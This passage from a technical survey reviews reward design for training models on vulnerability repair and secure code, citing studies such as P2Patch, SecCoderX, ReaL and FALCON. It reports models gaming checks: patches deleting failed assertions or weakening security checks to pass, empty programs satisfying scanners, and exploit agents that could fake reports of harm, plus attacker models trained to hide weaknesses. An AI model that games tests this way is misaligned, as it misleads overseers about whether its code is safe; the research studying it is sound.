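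Rajan excluded patches identical to the reference and probed one remaining attempt per task in 12 projects. Of the 873 attempts with a clear result, 530 (60.7%) behaved differently from the reference patch on some input. In 169 of the 873 (19.4%), the difference appeared on an input that the task description covers.

The 19.4% is an upper bound on wrong fixes within this sample, since some differences are harmless, such as results in a different order. No person labelled the 169 cases, but a language model judged 60 to be wrong fixes (6.9% of the 873), 91 harmless and 18 unclear. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 and called another 32 wrong. The share of wrong fixes is therefore 6.4% if both models must agree and 10.5% if one model's verdict is enough.

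Some of the wrong fixes had security holes. In a service that issues login tokens, one fix removed the checks for an encrypted connection and for the signature method. The model also judged 5.4% of the probed patches wrong in a second training set, R2E-Gym. One of those patches sent a cookie to every subdomain of a site, despite a setting meant to prevent this. Xiaomi's audit found the same tendency to pass tests by weakening safeguards.

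It isn't clear how much a few per cent of wrong patches harms training. Rajan makes no claim about this, and cites an experiment on short programming exercises in which leaky tests changed the held-out score by only 0.20 points. Arctic-SWE, which Rajan also cites, strengthened the tests in three training sets and reported gains. Security repair is a harder case, because wrong patches make up a much larger share of passing patches.

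### Better tests that reject the right answer

Rajan also tried to repair the hackable tasks by having a language model write extra tests meant to reject the wrong patches. Before using a test, Rajan ran it on the task's reference patch, which is correct. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference patch. Among those inspected, one imported code from the wrong place, and another asserted the opposite of the documented behavior. In training, such tests would reject correct patches.

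A language model judge, which read each test and decided whether it would block the wrong patch, was unreliable. Of its 92 positive verdicts, 61 could be checked by running the tests, and only 31 of those were right. Of the other 30 tests, 14 failed on the correct patch and 16 accepted both patches. In one run, the judge reported that 7 of 8 hackable tasks had been repaired, but execution confirmed only one.

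A more reliable rule is to keep a new test only if the reference patch passes it and the wrong patch fails it. With this rule, Rajan later produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data. The method needs few resources, but it requires both a trusted reference patch and a wrong patch that somebody has already found. Careful human repair can also miss flaws. After the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring tasks, Rajan still found 23 hackable tasks in a sample of 100 from the new version.

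### Security patches and the developers' new tests

Developers who fix a flaw often add a test for it at the same time. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) used these tests in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* to check machine-written patches that had already passed the usual oracle. They collected 209 vulnerabilities from 20 C and C++ projects. Three repair tools, each run with two language models, made five attempts per model at every flaw, or 6,270 in total.

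In 2,952 of them, the patch stopped the PoV and passed the project's existing tests. When the researchers added the developers' new test, 1,250 of those patches (42.3%) failed. The usual checks therefore inflated the number of successes by a factor of 1.73.

One of the flaws was in PHP's `range()` function, which builds a list of values between two endpoints. The old code checked whether both endpoints were text by adding the numeric codes of their types. Two pieces of text total 12 (6 each), but so do a decimal number (5) and an array (7), so the code treated an array as text and crashed. A repair tool added a check that raises an error unless both endpoints are text, which stopped the crash and passed PHP's existing tests.

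But PHP allows mixed endpoints. The call `range(9.9, '0')` should return ten numbers counting down from 9.9, and the developers' new test checks for exactly that list. With the tool's patch, the call ended in an error. The developers had instead corrected the faulty sum, so that mixed endpoints went to the code for numbers.

The researchers then manually compared the 1,702 patches that passed every test with the developers' versions. About three quarters were equivalent, but 172 only bypassed a check, for instance by deleting the failed assertion or allocating far too much memory. Counting these as wrong raises the inflation factor to 1.93, slightly above the 1.83 that Shen and colleagues measured.

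The developers' tests probably also reject some sound patches. Many check that the program's output or error message exactly matches that of the developers' version, so a patch that handles the bad input safely but words its error differently would fail. Yu and colleagues attribute 41% of the failures to a wrong root cause, which they define as changing a different function from the developers. Such a patch can still be sound, and *CyberGym-E2E* found many that were. But a guard at the crash site often misses the cause. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which only about 60% of fixes changed a function on the crash stack, the chain of calls in the crash report.

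Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, repeated the test on 112 bugs in C, C++, Go and Rust. A high share of the models' patches stopped the PoV under ideal conditions, but the share that passed the developers' new tests remained low and rose only marginally with newer models. Le and colleagues also describe a false reject caused by the oracle. When an agent adds its own test to a file that the evaluation later edits, the edits conflict and a correct patch scores as a failure.

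The most worrying result for training is that the errors cluster by vulnerability. In the data of Yu and colleagues, the patches that passed the usual checks were all correct for 31% of the vulnerabilities and a mix of correct and wrong for 34%. For another 28%, they all failed the new test. A training group for a vulnerability in that 28% would contain no correct patch, so all the positive advantage would go to wrong ones, and more attempts would keep rewarding wrong patches.

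### Too narrow or too broad

Oracles for security repair accept patches that are too narrow if they miss variants of the attack. They also accept overly broad patches if they miss regressions, as with the patch that made PHP reject legitimate calls.

The two errors encourage opposite habits in a model. When the checks miss variants, training rewards the model for adding a check where the crash appeared and stopping as soon as the PoV no longer triggers it. If they miss regressions, the model is rewarded for refusing unusual input or removing features. A stricter check against one error can strengthen the habit that the other encourages, because training compares attempts within a group.

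Suppose a group of eight contains two correct patches, two that are too narrow, two that are too broad and two that don't stop the PoV at all. With the formula from *DeepSeekMath*, the advantages depend on the oracle as follows:

| Oracle | Correct | Too narrow | Too broad | PoV still works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoV only | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| PoV and attack variants | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
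| PoV and thorough functional tests | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| All three | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Adding attack variants stops the reward for narrow patches but increases the push towards broad ones from +0.58 to +1.00. A trainer who adds stronger attacks therefore also needs stronger functional tests.

### Making each bypass a requirement

Most repair tools keep working on a patch until it passes a fixed set of checks. P2Patch (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) adds to its checks whenever an attack on the patched program succeeds. One agent writes exploits and another writes patches, both using existing models without further training.

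The agents start with a description of a suspected flaw, including its type and its likely location in the code. They don't see the official fix, the flaw's public identifier or any published exploit, and they can't search the web. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The exploit agent has three attempts to write a PoV that works on the original program.
2. The patch agent changes the program until it blocks that PoV.
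3. The exploit agent attacks the patched program, looking for a different way to exploit the same flaw.
4. If execution confirms the new attack, the patch agent must block it too, and the exploit agent attacks again, for up to four rounds.

The list of required PoVs never shrinks. If e₀ is the first PoV and Pᵣ is the patched program under attack, the requirement set E starts as {e₀} and grows by the rule:

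$$E_{r+1}=E_r\cup\{e_{r+1}\}\quad\text{if } e_{r+1}\text{ reproduces the flaw on }P_r$$

The system accepts a final program P only if P blocks every e in E and causes no regression that the project's tests can detect. Tests that already failed on the original version don't count against the patch. Human reviewers then look for damage that the automatic checks missed.

In the comment reader, patch B would block the first PoV, but the exploit agent could then submit a file with different numbers. The patch agent might add a second special case, but another file would defeat that too, and a general length check soon becomes the easier solution. If the exploit agent succeeds in the fourth round, however, the patch agent responds with a new patch and the process ends before that patch is attacked. This happened in four of the 101 runs.

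### Why an inconclusive run earns no credit

A PoV can fail for reasons unrelated to security. The project may not build, the run may time out, or a file that the PoV needs may be missing. P2Patch therefore classifies each outcome as reproduced, blocked or inconclusive. An attack counts as blocked only if the PoV ran and the harmful effect didn't appear.

P2Patch gives neither agent credit for inconclusive runs, and it rejects the repair if a required PoV stays inconclusive. If these runs counted as blocked, a patch that broke the build would be scored as stopping every exploit. A model in training would soon learn to do this, since breaking a program is much easier than repairing it. Counting the runs as reproduced could make a good patch look vulnerable just because the machine was slow.

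IBM's BugStone-E2E, described in *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026), adds a second safeguard by requiring the exploit to fail on the patched program and work again once the patch is removed. If the test environment has broken down, the exploit fails both times and the patch gets no credit. This check doesn't by itself expose a patch that breaks the program, because removing such a patch also brings the exploit back, so a reward would need both safeguards.

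P2Patch also restricts what each agent may edit. The exploit agent can't weaken the program to make an attack easier, and the patch agent can't delete or alter the PoVs. The system takes a snapshot of the protected files before each turn and undoes any forbidden change.

### A path check that failed for nine years

The Java library plexus-utils, used by many projects built with Maven, can unpack archives. An archive lists a name for each file, and a name that begins with `../` points to the directory above. The library wrote each file to the path given by its name, so a malicious archive could place a file outside the directory chosen for unpacking.

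In 2016, the developers added a check that each file's full path starts with the path of the unpacking directory. This stopped the reported attack and every variant that used more `../` steps to climb further up. But the check compared paths character by character instead of directory by directory, so it let through files in neighbouring directories whose names began the same way. For example, if the unpacking directory is `/tmp/x/target`, the path of a file in `/tmp/x/target_EVIL` also starts with `/tmp/x/target`.

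The developers fixed this in 2025 by putting both paths into a standard form, then comparing against the directory's path with a slash added at the end. By then, someone had independently rediscovered the gap, and it received its own identifier, CVE-2025-67030.

Replaying the original exploit would not have revealed the mistake, and neither would variants that only climbed further up the directory tree. A sanitizer would also have missed it, because writing a file to the wrong place causes no memory error. To find the mistake, someone had to examine what the new check compared.

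### What the extra attacks achieved

Iranmanesh and colleagues tested P2Patch on 101 known vulnerabilities, 60 in Java and 41 in C or C++. In 41 runs (41%), the exploit agent broke a patch that had already blocked the first PoV, and it found 68 of these bypasses in total. The system rejects exact repeats of an earlier attack but doesn't automatically check that a bypass uses a different idea, so the share of runs with a distinct bypass may be below 41%.

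The researchers tested the final patches with other PoVs, which they wrote by hand and withheld from the agents. The first set has 324 attacks that the official fixes block. The second has 66 attacks that still work after the official fix, covering 40 of the vulnerabilities. The 2016 gap in plexus-utils allowed this second kind of attack. The table shows the average share of withheld attacks blocked per vulnerability, counting any vulnerability that a method failed to repair as zero.

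| Method | Attacks the official fix blocks | Attacks the official fix misses |
|---|---|---|
| One repair attempt from the description | 78.1% | 42.1% |
| The same, with a PoV to block | 80.9% | 47.1% |
| Full P2Patch, with attacks on the patch | 84.7% | 62.5% |

All three methods used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, in the same harness. Most of the improvement came from attacking the patch, and the gain from the first PoV alone was too small to distinguish from chance. On attacks that the official fix blocks, the full method did better than a single attempt for 17 vulnerabilities, worse for three and equally well for 81. It blocked all of these attacks for 76 vulnerabilities, compared with 65 for a single attempt. The remaining quarter had at least one unblocked attack or no accepted patch.

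In one of the three losses, involving the Java library Hutool, relying on a single example made the patch too narrow. The first PoV led the patch agent to close one route to the flaw, while the agent that had only the description closed several. Coverage fell from 80% to 20%. The exploit agent found none of the remaining routes, so the loop never corrected the mistake.

The second column matters because developers' fixes often serve as the standard for judging patches, and an oracle that treats the official fix as perfect can't reward a model for writing a better one. Developers later closed 14 of the gaps that the researchers' attacks had exposed, typically about two years after the first fix. Nine others were still open in August 2026, and the researchers reported them privately to the eight affected projects.

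Even with this loop, automated checks were not enough. With Haiku, human reviewers rejected only one of the 99 patches that passed every automated check. When the researchers replaced Haiku with GPT-5.6-luna, reviewers rejected 26 of 92. A trainer who used only the automated part would reward those rejected patches, and the rate of false accepts would depend heavily on the model.

### Turning the procedure into a reward

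A trainer could reward the patch agent only when its patch withstands the attacks. In the experiment with Haiku, the patch withstood them in 58 of the 99 runs that reached this stage. At that rate, if attempts were independent and all flaws equally hard, only about 1% of groups of eight would consist entirely of passes, compared with 78% for a model that passes a single-PoV check 97% of the time. The model could therefore learn from more of the groups.

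A fair comparison must test every patch in a group against the same pool of confirmed attacks, as in DARPA's final. Otherwise, one patch might fail only because it was tested against a better exploit. Each attack should also work on the original program, so that it tests the reported flaw and not a new one that another patch introduced.

Deciding what counts as a successful attack is harder for flaws that don't cause a crash. The PoV must itself check for the harm, such as a file appearing in the wrong directory. An exploit agent rewarded for each bypass therefore has an incentive to write a PoV that falsely reports harm. Rejecting every PoV that also succeeds against the official fix would catch these fakes, but it would also discard real attacks that the official fix misses, including the one on plexus-utils.

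The held-out score isn't a safe reward as it stands either. It is the share of attacks blocked, not counting runs with inconclusive results. Suppose a patch blocks two of five attacks and the other three succeed, for a score of 40%. A worse patch that blocked the same two but made the other three time out would score 100%. This does little harm in an evaluation, but a model in training could exploit it. The held-out attacks should also stay hidden from training, because they are the only independent measure of whether the training worked.

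The full P2Patch procedure cost an average of $2.09 per vulnerability, against $0.45 for a single repair attempt, and half of the runs took 26 minutes or longer. Xiaomi's training included roughly 1,000 attempts at security tasks per step. That many attempts would cost about $2,100 per step with P2Patch, compared with $450 for single repairs. Sharing attacks across a group would lower the cost, since replaying a PoV needs no model. Stopping after two rounds would also save money, and the last two rounds added only 0.2 points of coverage on attacks that the official fix blocks and 2.6 points on the others.

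Training only the patch agent and leaving the exploit agent unchanged takes the least compute, but the patch agent may learn to stop that particular attacker and little else. Training the exploit agent too, with a reward for each bypass, would put more pressure on the patch agent. But this directly trains a model to defeat security fixes, including fixes already in use. Iranmanesh and colleagues acknowledge the risk and withheld 30 of the 66 attacks that the official fixes miss, because they couldn't confirm that the projects had closed those gaps. A trained exploit agent could produce new attacks of this kind, and its users might not withhold them.

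If the same model acts as both defender and attacker and is rewarded only when the final patch survives, it can succeed by attacking its own patches badly. Each role needs a separate reward. Even then, an attacker and a defender built from the same model are likely to overlook the same things.

### Training attacker and defender together

Several projects from 2025 and 2026 train opposing roles at the same time, but none described here trains an exploit writer against a model that patches existing flaws.

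*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) comes closest to repair. It trains one model both to insert bugs into software and to fix them. Training on both roles worked better than training on either alone. Training only to insert bugs made the model worse, and training only to fix them relied on a stock of earlier bugs, without a steady supply of new, harder ones. These were ordinary bugs that tests could detect, so the result suggests, but doesn't establish, that joint training could help security repair. *GPT-Red* (2026) applies joint training to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads.

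Researchers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) came closer to software security. Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Pressure*, train one set of models to make a requested change to a program while hiding a known type of weakness in it, and another set to review the change. The reviewers give a verdict and, in one version, the location of the weakness, but they don't repair it. The attacker's reward is:

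$$R_{\text{attacker}}=F\times(1-q)$$

For a change meant to be vulnerable, F is 1 if the change builds, passes the tests, completes the requested task and contains a weakness that a real exploit can trigger, and 0 otherwise. The attacker therefore gains nothing from code that only looks dangerous. The value q, between 0 and 1, measures how well the reviewers judged the change. The attacker must also write harmless changes, so a reviewer can't succeed by flagging everything. For these, F is 1 only if no exploit works.

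The trained 7-billion-parameter reviewer reached 64.8% balanced accuracy on four unfamiliar applications. This measure averages the success rates on vulnerable and harmless changes, so guessing scores 50%. Ordinary security fine-tuning reached 59.3%, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 60.4% without special training. A 9-billion-parameter version that searched whole projects missed most of the 172 published flaws, but it found 23, compared with 10 after ordinary fine-tuning and 7 with no training.

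Joint training also makes progress hard to judge. Pahwa and colleagues observed that the reviewer's reward keeps rising when the attacker stops improving, so a high reward may only mean that the opponent is weak. They instead measure progress against older opponents and an outside attacker. They also keep four models on each side, because a single pair tends to settle on one strategy and stop learning.

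*CyberDual* (2026) outlines a reward that would include repair. An attacker scores if its PoV still crashes the program after review, and a reviewer scores if its revised code builds and stops the PoV. The reviewer may not undo the whole change or interfere with the sanitizer. The training would also need to include harmless changes, so that a reviewer can't win by deleting or rewriting code broadly. The researchers didn't run this training. They recommend testing every finished model in both roles before release, because a model deployed as a reviewer can also serve as an attacker.

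## Rewarding code for the absence of vulnerabilities: SecCoderX

If a model writes the comment reader from scratch, there is no PoV to replay, but the program may read past its buffer or have a different vulnerability.

*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces SecCoderX, a method that uses a second language model to search for such vulnerabilities. Vul-R2 also used a model to judge patches, but that model could compare each patch with the developers' fix, whereas SecCoderX has no correct solution to compare with.

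### Coding tasks that invite a mistake

Vulnerability-detection datasets contain many pairs of flawed and repaired code, each labelled with a number from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software weakness. They don't include the requests that led programmers to write the code, so they can't serve directly as coding tasks for training a model.

SecCoderX works backwards from the flawed code to a plausible request. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the code and lists five or ten kinds of software that might need similar code. The system then picks one of five programming languages at random, and a model writes a task in which a programmer is likely to make the same type of mistake. The task must not mention the weakness or ask for unsafe code.

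One source function reads a server's default-directory setting and has a link-following flaw, which lets an attacker use a link to redirect the program to a file it shouldn't access. Gemini used this function to generate scenarios involving a build system, a deployment tool and an audio editor. The build-system task is to write a Python function that creates an output directory and rejects paths outside the workspace. The task description doesn't mention links, so a solution that checks only the text of the path would meet the obvious requirement but still have the flaw.

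The result was about 24,000 tasks covering 24 types of weakness. The model attempted each task ten times in each of five passes through the set, so the judge had to assess up to 1.2 million programs. The researchers rejected conventional static analysers partly because they found them too slow for that volume. Many also support only certain weaknesses and need code that compiles, but the tasks often ask for a single function, which may not compile on its own.

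### Training the judge

The judge began as Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. It first learned to imitate about 37,000 written analyses by GPT-4.1. Each analysis summarises what the code does, lists weaknesses it might have, and checks each one. The judge then went through reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when its verdict matched the dataset's label and 0 otherwise. It also receives the CWE type that the task was designed to provoke, so it can check for that particular weakness.

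On average across four detection benchmarks, the finished judge caught 81% of the vulnerable code, and 59% of its alarms were correct. Its combined score was slightly better than that of GPT-4.1, a weak baseline. On the PrimeVul benchmark, only 50% of its alarms were correct. That test has 870 functions, twice the 435 flaws on which Wen and colleagues tested Vul-R2, so half the functions may be vulnerable and half their repaired versions. If so, the judge flagged about 81% of the vulnerable functions and 80% of the repaired ones, and could hardly tell them apart.

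The judge can also reach a correct verdict for a false reason. In an example meant to show its improvement, it correctly labels a function from the machine-learning library TensorFlow as vulnerable to an out-of-bounds write. According to its explanation, the function writes to memory before checking whether the batch number is too large, but the printed code does that check first. The code fails to check whether the number is negative, and the explanation omits this. Because training scored only the verdict, it rewarded this kind of answer as much as a sound analysis.

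### Four rewards in one formula

A model could satisfy the judge by writing nothing, so SecCoderX adds rewards meant to preserve function. Writing unit tests for 24,000 tasks would have taken a lot of work. Instead, the system compares each program y with y₀, the same model's answer before training, on the assumption that code of similar length and structure probably does the same thing.

The security reward, r_vul, is 2 if the judge finds the program secure and 0 otherwise. The format reward, r_fmt, is 1 if the code is properly marked off as a code block. The similarity reward, r_ast, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the old answer's syntax tree also appears in the new one, ignoring names. The length reward depends on ΔL, the relative change in the number of lines:

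$$r_{\text{len}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } -30\%\le\Delta L\le +50\%\\ -0.5 & \text{if } -50\%<\Delta L<-30\%\\ -2 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The total is:

$$r=r_{\text{fmt}}+r_{\text{vul}}+r_{\text{len}}+r_{\text{vul}}\,r_{\text{len}}\,(1+r_{\text{ast}})$$

The last term gives a large bonus to code that the judge calls secure and that also has an acceptable length. For a correctly formatted answer with similarity a, the formula gives these totals:

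| Length compared with the old answer | Judged secure | Judged vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| From 30% shorter to 50% longer | 6 + 2a | 2 |
| 30% to 50% shorter | 1.5 − a | 0.5 |
| Outside both ranges | −3 − 4a | −1 |

The formula stops the model from submitting empty code, which scores −3, but it can also score secure programs below vulnerable ones. A secure program that is 40% shorter than the old code, perhaps because it calls a safe library function, scores at most 1.5, while a vulnerable program of the old length scores 2. The lowest scores go to secure programs that keep nearly all the old code and add many checks. If a six-line function grows to ten lines, a 67% increase, its score can approach −7.

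The formula doesn't test whether the program works. If the old answer was wrong, the similarity reward encourages the model to stay close to it.

SecCoderX uses the total reward in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the group comparison method from *DeepSeekMath*. When a group of ten includes both secure and vulnerable programs of normal length, the security verdict largely determines the advantages. When the judge approves all ten, only similarity still varies. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences in similarity, so the update trains the model only to resemble its original version, whose habits the training was meant to change.

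### Results before and after training

The main measure is the effective safety rate (ESR). It gives credit for secure code only to the extent that the code also works:

$$\text{ESR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,s_i$$

Here sᵢ is 1 if program i passes the benchmark's security check and 0 otherwise, and fᵢ is its functionality score, from 0 to 1. A secure program that passes half its tests counts as half a success.

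These scores come from two benchmarks. CWEval runs functional and security tests on the code. CyberSecEval, from Meta, scans the code for insecure patterns and has no functional tests, so Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the code's functionality. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ test general coding, and their columns show how often the first attempt passed. All figures are percentages, measured before and after training.

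| Model | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | CyberSecEval ESR | CWEval ESR | Average ESR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 26.0 → 28.3 | 37.6 → 42.1 | 21.0 → 25.8 | 19.0 → 18.1 | 20.0 → 21.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 75.0 → 77.7 | 57.8 → 61.5 | 26.5 → 29.5 | 30.4 → 34.3 | 28.4 → 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 79.9 → 82.7 | 65.0 → 67.5 | 32.0 → 37.3 | 32.9 → 34.3 | 32.5 → 35.8 |

The paper's headline improvement of about 10% is relative, equal to 2 to 3.5 percentage points. On CWEval, which evaluates code by running it, one model got slightly worse. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 1.4 points, equivalent to fewer than two of the benchmark's 119 tasks.

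SecCoderX's better result is that general coding ability didn't suffer. Two earlier methods, ProSec and SafeCoder, made code safer by the scanner's standard but considerably less useful. On CyberSecEval, ProSec raised the larger Qwen model's safety rate from 61.5% to 69.3%, almost exactly as much as SecCoderX did, but the model's functional score fell from 54.3% to 25.7% and its average ESR dropped to 20.5%. SafeCoder's average ESR was 20.2%.

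Removing the security verdict from the reward lowered the larger Qwen model's average ESR by 2.6 points, to just above where it started. Removing the similarity reward lowered functionality but raised ESR slightly, and ESR on CWEval reached 37.0% instead of 34.3%. The similarity reward seems to have kept the model from writing some solutions that were both secure and functional.

The paper's example of improved code is also less convincing than it looks. The task is to add a slash to a piece of text. The original program measures the text, reserves enough memory and copies it with `strcpy`, which is often considered unsafe because it doesn't check the size of its destination. The trained model's version copies a fixed number of characters. The paper calls the original an overflow risk, but it would overflow only if something lengthened the text between measuring and copying. Both programs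 are safe in ordinary use, and the main change is that the second avoids a function that scanners flag.

### Rewards from static analysis

A static analyser gives the same result every time it checks the same code, which avoids one problem with a learned judge. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, built their own analyser for a method called ReaL. The analyser traces how data moves through a program and flags cases where untrusted input can reach a dangerous operation, such as a database query, without first passing through a safeguard. It errs on the side of flagging too much.

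In early experiments, the researchers rewarded only a clean scan, and the model learned to write empty programs or comments. ReaL therefore averages the scan result with the share of unit tests passed:

$$r=\alpha\,r_{\text{quality}}+(1-\alpha)\,r_{\text{function}},\qquad \alpha=\tfrac12$$

Code that doesn't run gets −1. The team then trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with each half of the reward separately. The table shows the results on SecCodePLT+, which covers varied security tasks, and SafeSQL, which covers writing database queries.

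| Training reward | SecCodePLT+: works | Clean | Both | SafeSQL: works | Clean | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 39.0% | 11.0% | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Tests only | 78.0% | 34.8% | 28.7% | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| Scan only | 34.1% | 83.5% | 28.7% | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% |
| Both | 75.6% | 82.9% | 61.6% | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |

The most striking result is on SafeSQL, where training on tests alone cut the share of the model's queries that were clean from 88% to 6%. Queries that insert user input directly still pass ordinary tests, so nothing in the reward discouraged them. Xiaomi also saw its models loosen safeguards but did not report by how much.

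The absolute scores for clean code deserve more caution because the analyser that supplied the reward also graded the results. Yao and colleagues report that training with their analyser worked better than training with security unit tests, but this comparison was also based on that analyser's grades.

Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, use Bandit, an open-source scanner for Python, in a pilot with a small DeepSeek model. Their reward is:

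$$R=0.6\,R_{\text{func}}+0.4\,R_{\text{sec}}$$

To help a weak model learn, R_func gives partial credit. A program gets 0.2 if it parses, rising to 0.4 if it also runs and 0.6 if it also prints anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. An empty file parses and runs, and Bandit finds nothing wrong with it, so its total reward is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.64. A program that prints a single zero gets 0.76 even if it passes no tests. Both get more than a program that passes every test but has the worst security score, which gets 0.60.

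On 20 held-out problems, Bandit found no fault in any program from the best version of the model, but only 12 of the programs were valid Python and only one passed any test. Another version wrote valid Python 15% of the time, and Bandit found no fault in its programs either. A reward based on Bandit alone would have given all these programs full marks. The pilot illustrates that a clean scan means little when the program doesn't work, but it is tiny and didn't train on security alone. ReaL's early experiments are better evidence that training on security alone produces empty code.

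Both formulas add the scores, so a high security score can make up for broken code. Multiplying them, as Xiaomi did with its test and quality scores, would prevent this. *SecureVibe* (2026) falls between the two approaches. It gives partial credit for working code and penalizes a solution that breaks existing functions, even if it passes the security tests.

### Teaching rules and rewarding single tokens

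PurpCode, a 2025 method, adds explicit reasoning by teaching the model security rules and how to apply them before reinforcement learning begins. In the comparison by Wu, Du and colleagues, the 14-billion-parameter PurpCode model had the highest safety rate on CyberSecEval, 76.5%. But its average ESR was 32.0%, compared with 41.8% for an ordinary Qwen coding model of the same size, so the cautious reasoning doesn't seem to have produced more code that was both safe and useful.

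Quan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, address a different weakness in the usual reward, which applies equally to the whole program even though a single missing character can create a vulnerability. They first use a framework called Vul2Safe to turn real vulnerabilities into training tasks. A teacher model then marks the tokens, or short pieces of text, that make the code secure. Each marked token gets a fixed bonus α. If the program has a vulnerability, the teacher spreads a penalty over all the program's tokens.

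On CWEval's C and C++ tasks, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model initially wrote programs that were both correct and secure 28.9% of the time. Imitation training raised this to 32.7%, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 30.8%, and token rewards raised it to 38.5%. The scores look like multiples of 1/52, which would make the last gain about four tasks. The bonus may also encourage padding, since it grows with every marked token while the penalty for a given flaw stays the same. A flawed program with enough redundant checks could outscore a shorter one with no flaw.

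### What an alarm is worth

A judge's accuracy doesn't by itself determine how useful its verdicts are. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time on both safe and vulnerable code, and a fraction p of the programs are vulnerable. The share of its alarms that are true is:

$$P(\text{vulnerable}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.9p}{0.9p+0.1(1-p)}$$

If p = 50%, 500 of 1,000 programs are vulnerable. The judge flags 450 of them and 50 of the 500 safe programs, so 90% of its flags are correct. If p = 2%, it flags 18 of the 20 vulnerable programs and 98 of the 980 safe ones, so only 18 of its 116 flags, or about 16%, are correct.

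| Programs that are vulnerable | Alarms that are true | Approved programs that are vulnerable | Variation in reward due to real differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 96% | 25% | 57% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 64% |
| 10% | 50% | 1.2% | 39% |
| 2% | 16% | 0.2% | 12% |

The signal therefore weakens as the model improves. In a group of ten independent attempts with p = 2%, there is a 53% chance that every program is safe but the judge flags at least one, so that the group's security update is based entirely on false alarms. SecCoderX's provocative tasks help because they keep the share of vulnerable programs high.

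The judge's random mistakes partly cancel out over many attempts, since secure programs still score higher on average, but its consistent mistakes don't. If the judge always penalizes a certain safe construction, training will remove it. If the judge always misses a certain flaw, the reward won't keep that flaw from becoming more common.

Real judges can do much worse than 90%. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, tested several on code with known results from CWEval. When GPT-5.2 read the source code, it caught 72% of the insecure cases but also flagged 50% of the secure ones. At those rates, 59% of alarms are correct when half the code is vulnerable, but under 3% are correct when 2% of the code is vulnerable.

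GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 61% to 88% when it read a record of what the program had done on one input, because it no longer had to work out what every possible run would do. Fixed rules applied to the same kind of record reached 97.5%, but even they would give slightly more false alarms than correct ones if only 2% of the cases were insecure.

### Whether the gains survive real attacks

These measurements come from the development of FALCON, a system that attacks newly written code and uses the results as feedback. An attacking model writes scripts that call the code with hostile inputs. A separate verifier decides whether an attack succeeded by checking for crashes and 21 signs of harm, such as an injected command. FALCON throws out scripts that fake an attack, for example by replacing the function under test or performing the forbidden operation themselves.

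During training, FALCON lowers the security reward only if a crash or one of the fixed rules proves a violation. An attack that produces no evidence counts as a pass, whereas P2Patch gives no credit for inconclusive runs. FALCON's approach protects sound code from false alarms, but vulnerable code also passes if the attacker is too weak to expose the flaw.

Le, Jang and colleagues trained two Qwen models with different security rewards, each averaged with the share of unit tests passed. One of the rewards, SecCodePRM, is a learned model that scores code for security. Each version's training reward rose steadily. The table shows how many programs were both correct and secure on held-out tests.

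| Security reward | 3-billion model | 7-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| ReaL's static analyser | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| SecCodePRM | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| ReaL and SecCodePRM | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and ReaL | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 52.0% | 77.3% |

When the smaller model was trained with either ReaL or SecCodePRM alone, its held-out score eventually fell while its training reward kept rising. Averaging the two didn't help, but adding real attacks to either one did. So a learned judge seems useful as long as something else checks the program's behaviour. The comparison didn't include SecCoderX's judge, so the best evidence on SecCoderX is still its small and mixed gains on CWEval.

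In a related experiment without training, GPT-5.4 mini revised its CWEval programs over five rounds, using one kind of feedback at a time. When the feedback came from a language model that judged the source code, the share of programs that model rated secure rose by 16 points, but the held-out score didn't change. With the static analyser CodeQL, the held-out score rose by 6.7 points, and with FALCON it rose by 25.2 points, to 86.6%.

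### How secure current models' code is

CWEval's tasks are short, with solutions of about ten lines. BaxBench tasks require complete web backends, the part of an application that handles requests and data. According to *MACGen* (2026), BaxBench tests each backend through its public interface and then runs exploits written by experts. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) reports that these exploits succeeded against around half the backends that passed the functional tests. Both benchmarks count code as secure if it withstands the prepared attacks, whereas a proof could cover every input.

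Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) published a harder test, *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, in October 2026. They turned 150 vulnerabilities, most of them from public records, into 450 tasks in seven languages. For each vulnerability, an agent writes a function, a whole file or a larger part of the project. The instructions describe only what the software should do, and hidden tests check whether the code works and is secure. The researchers replaced the existing tests for the publicly recorded vulnerabilities because many inspected the text of the code, and some would accept a solution just for containing certain comments.

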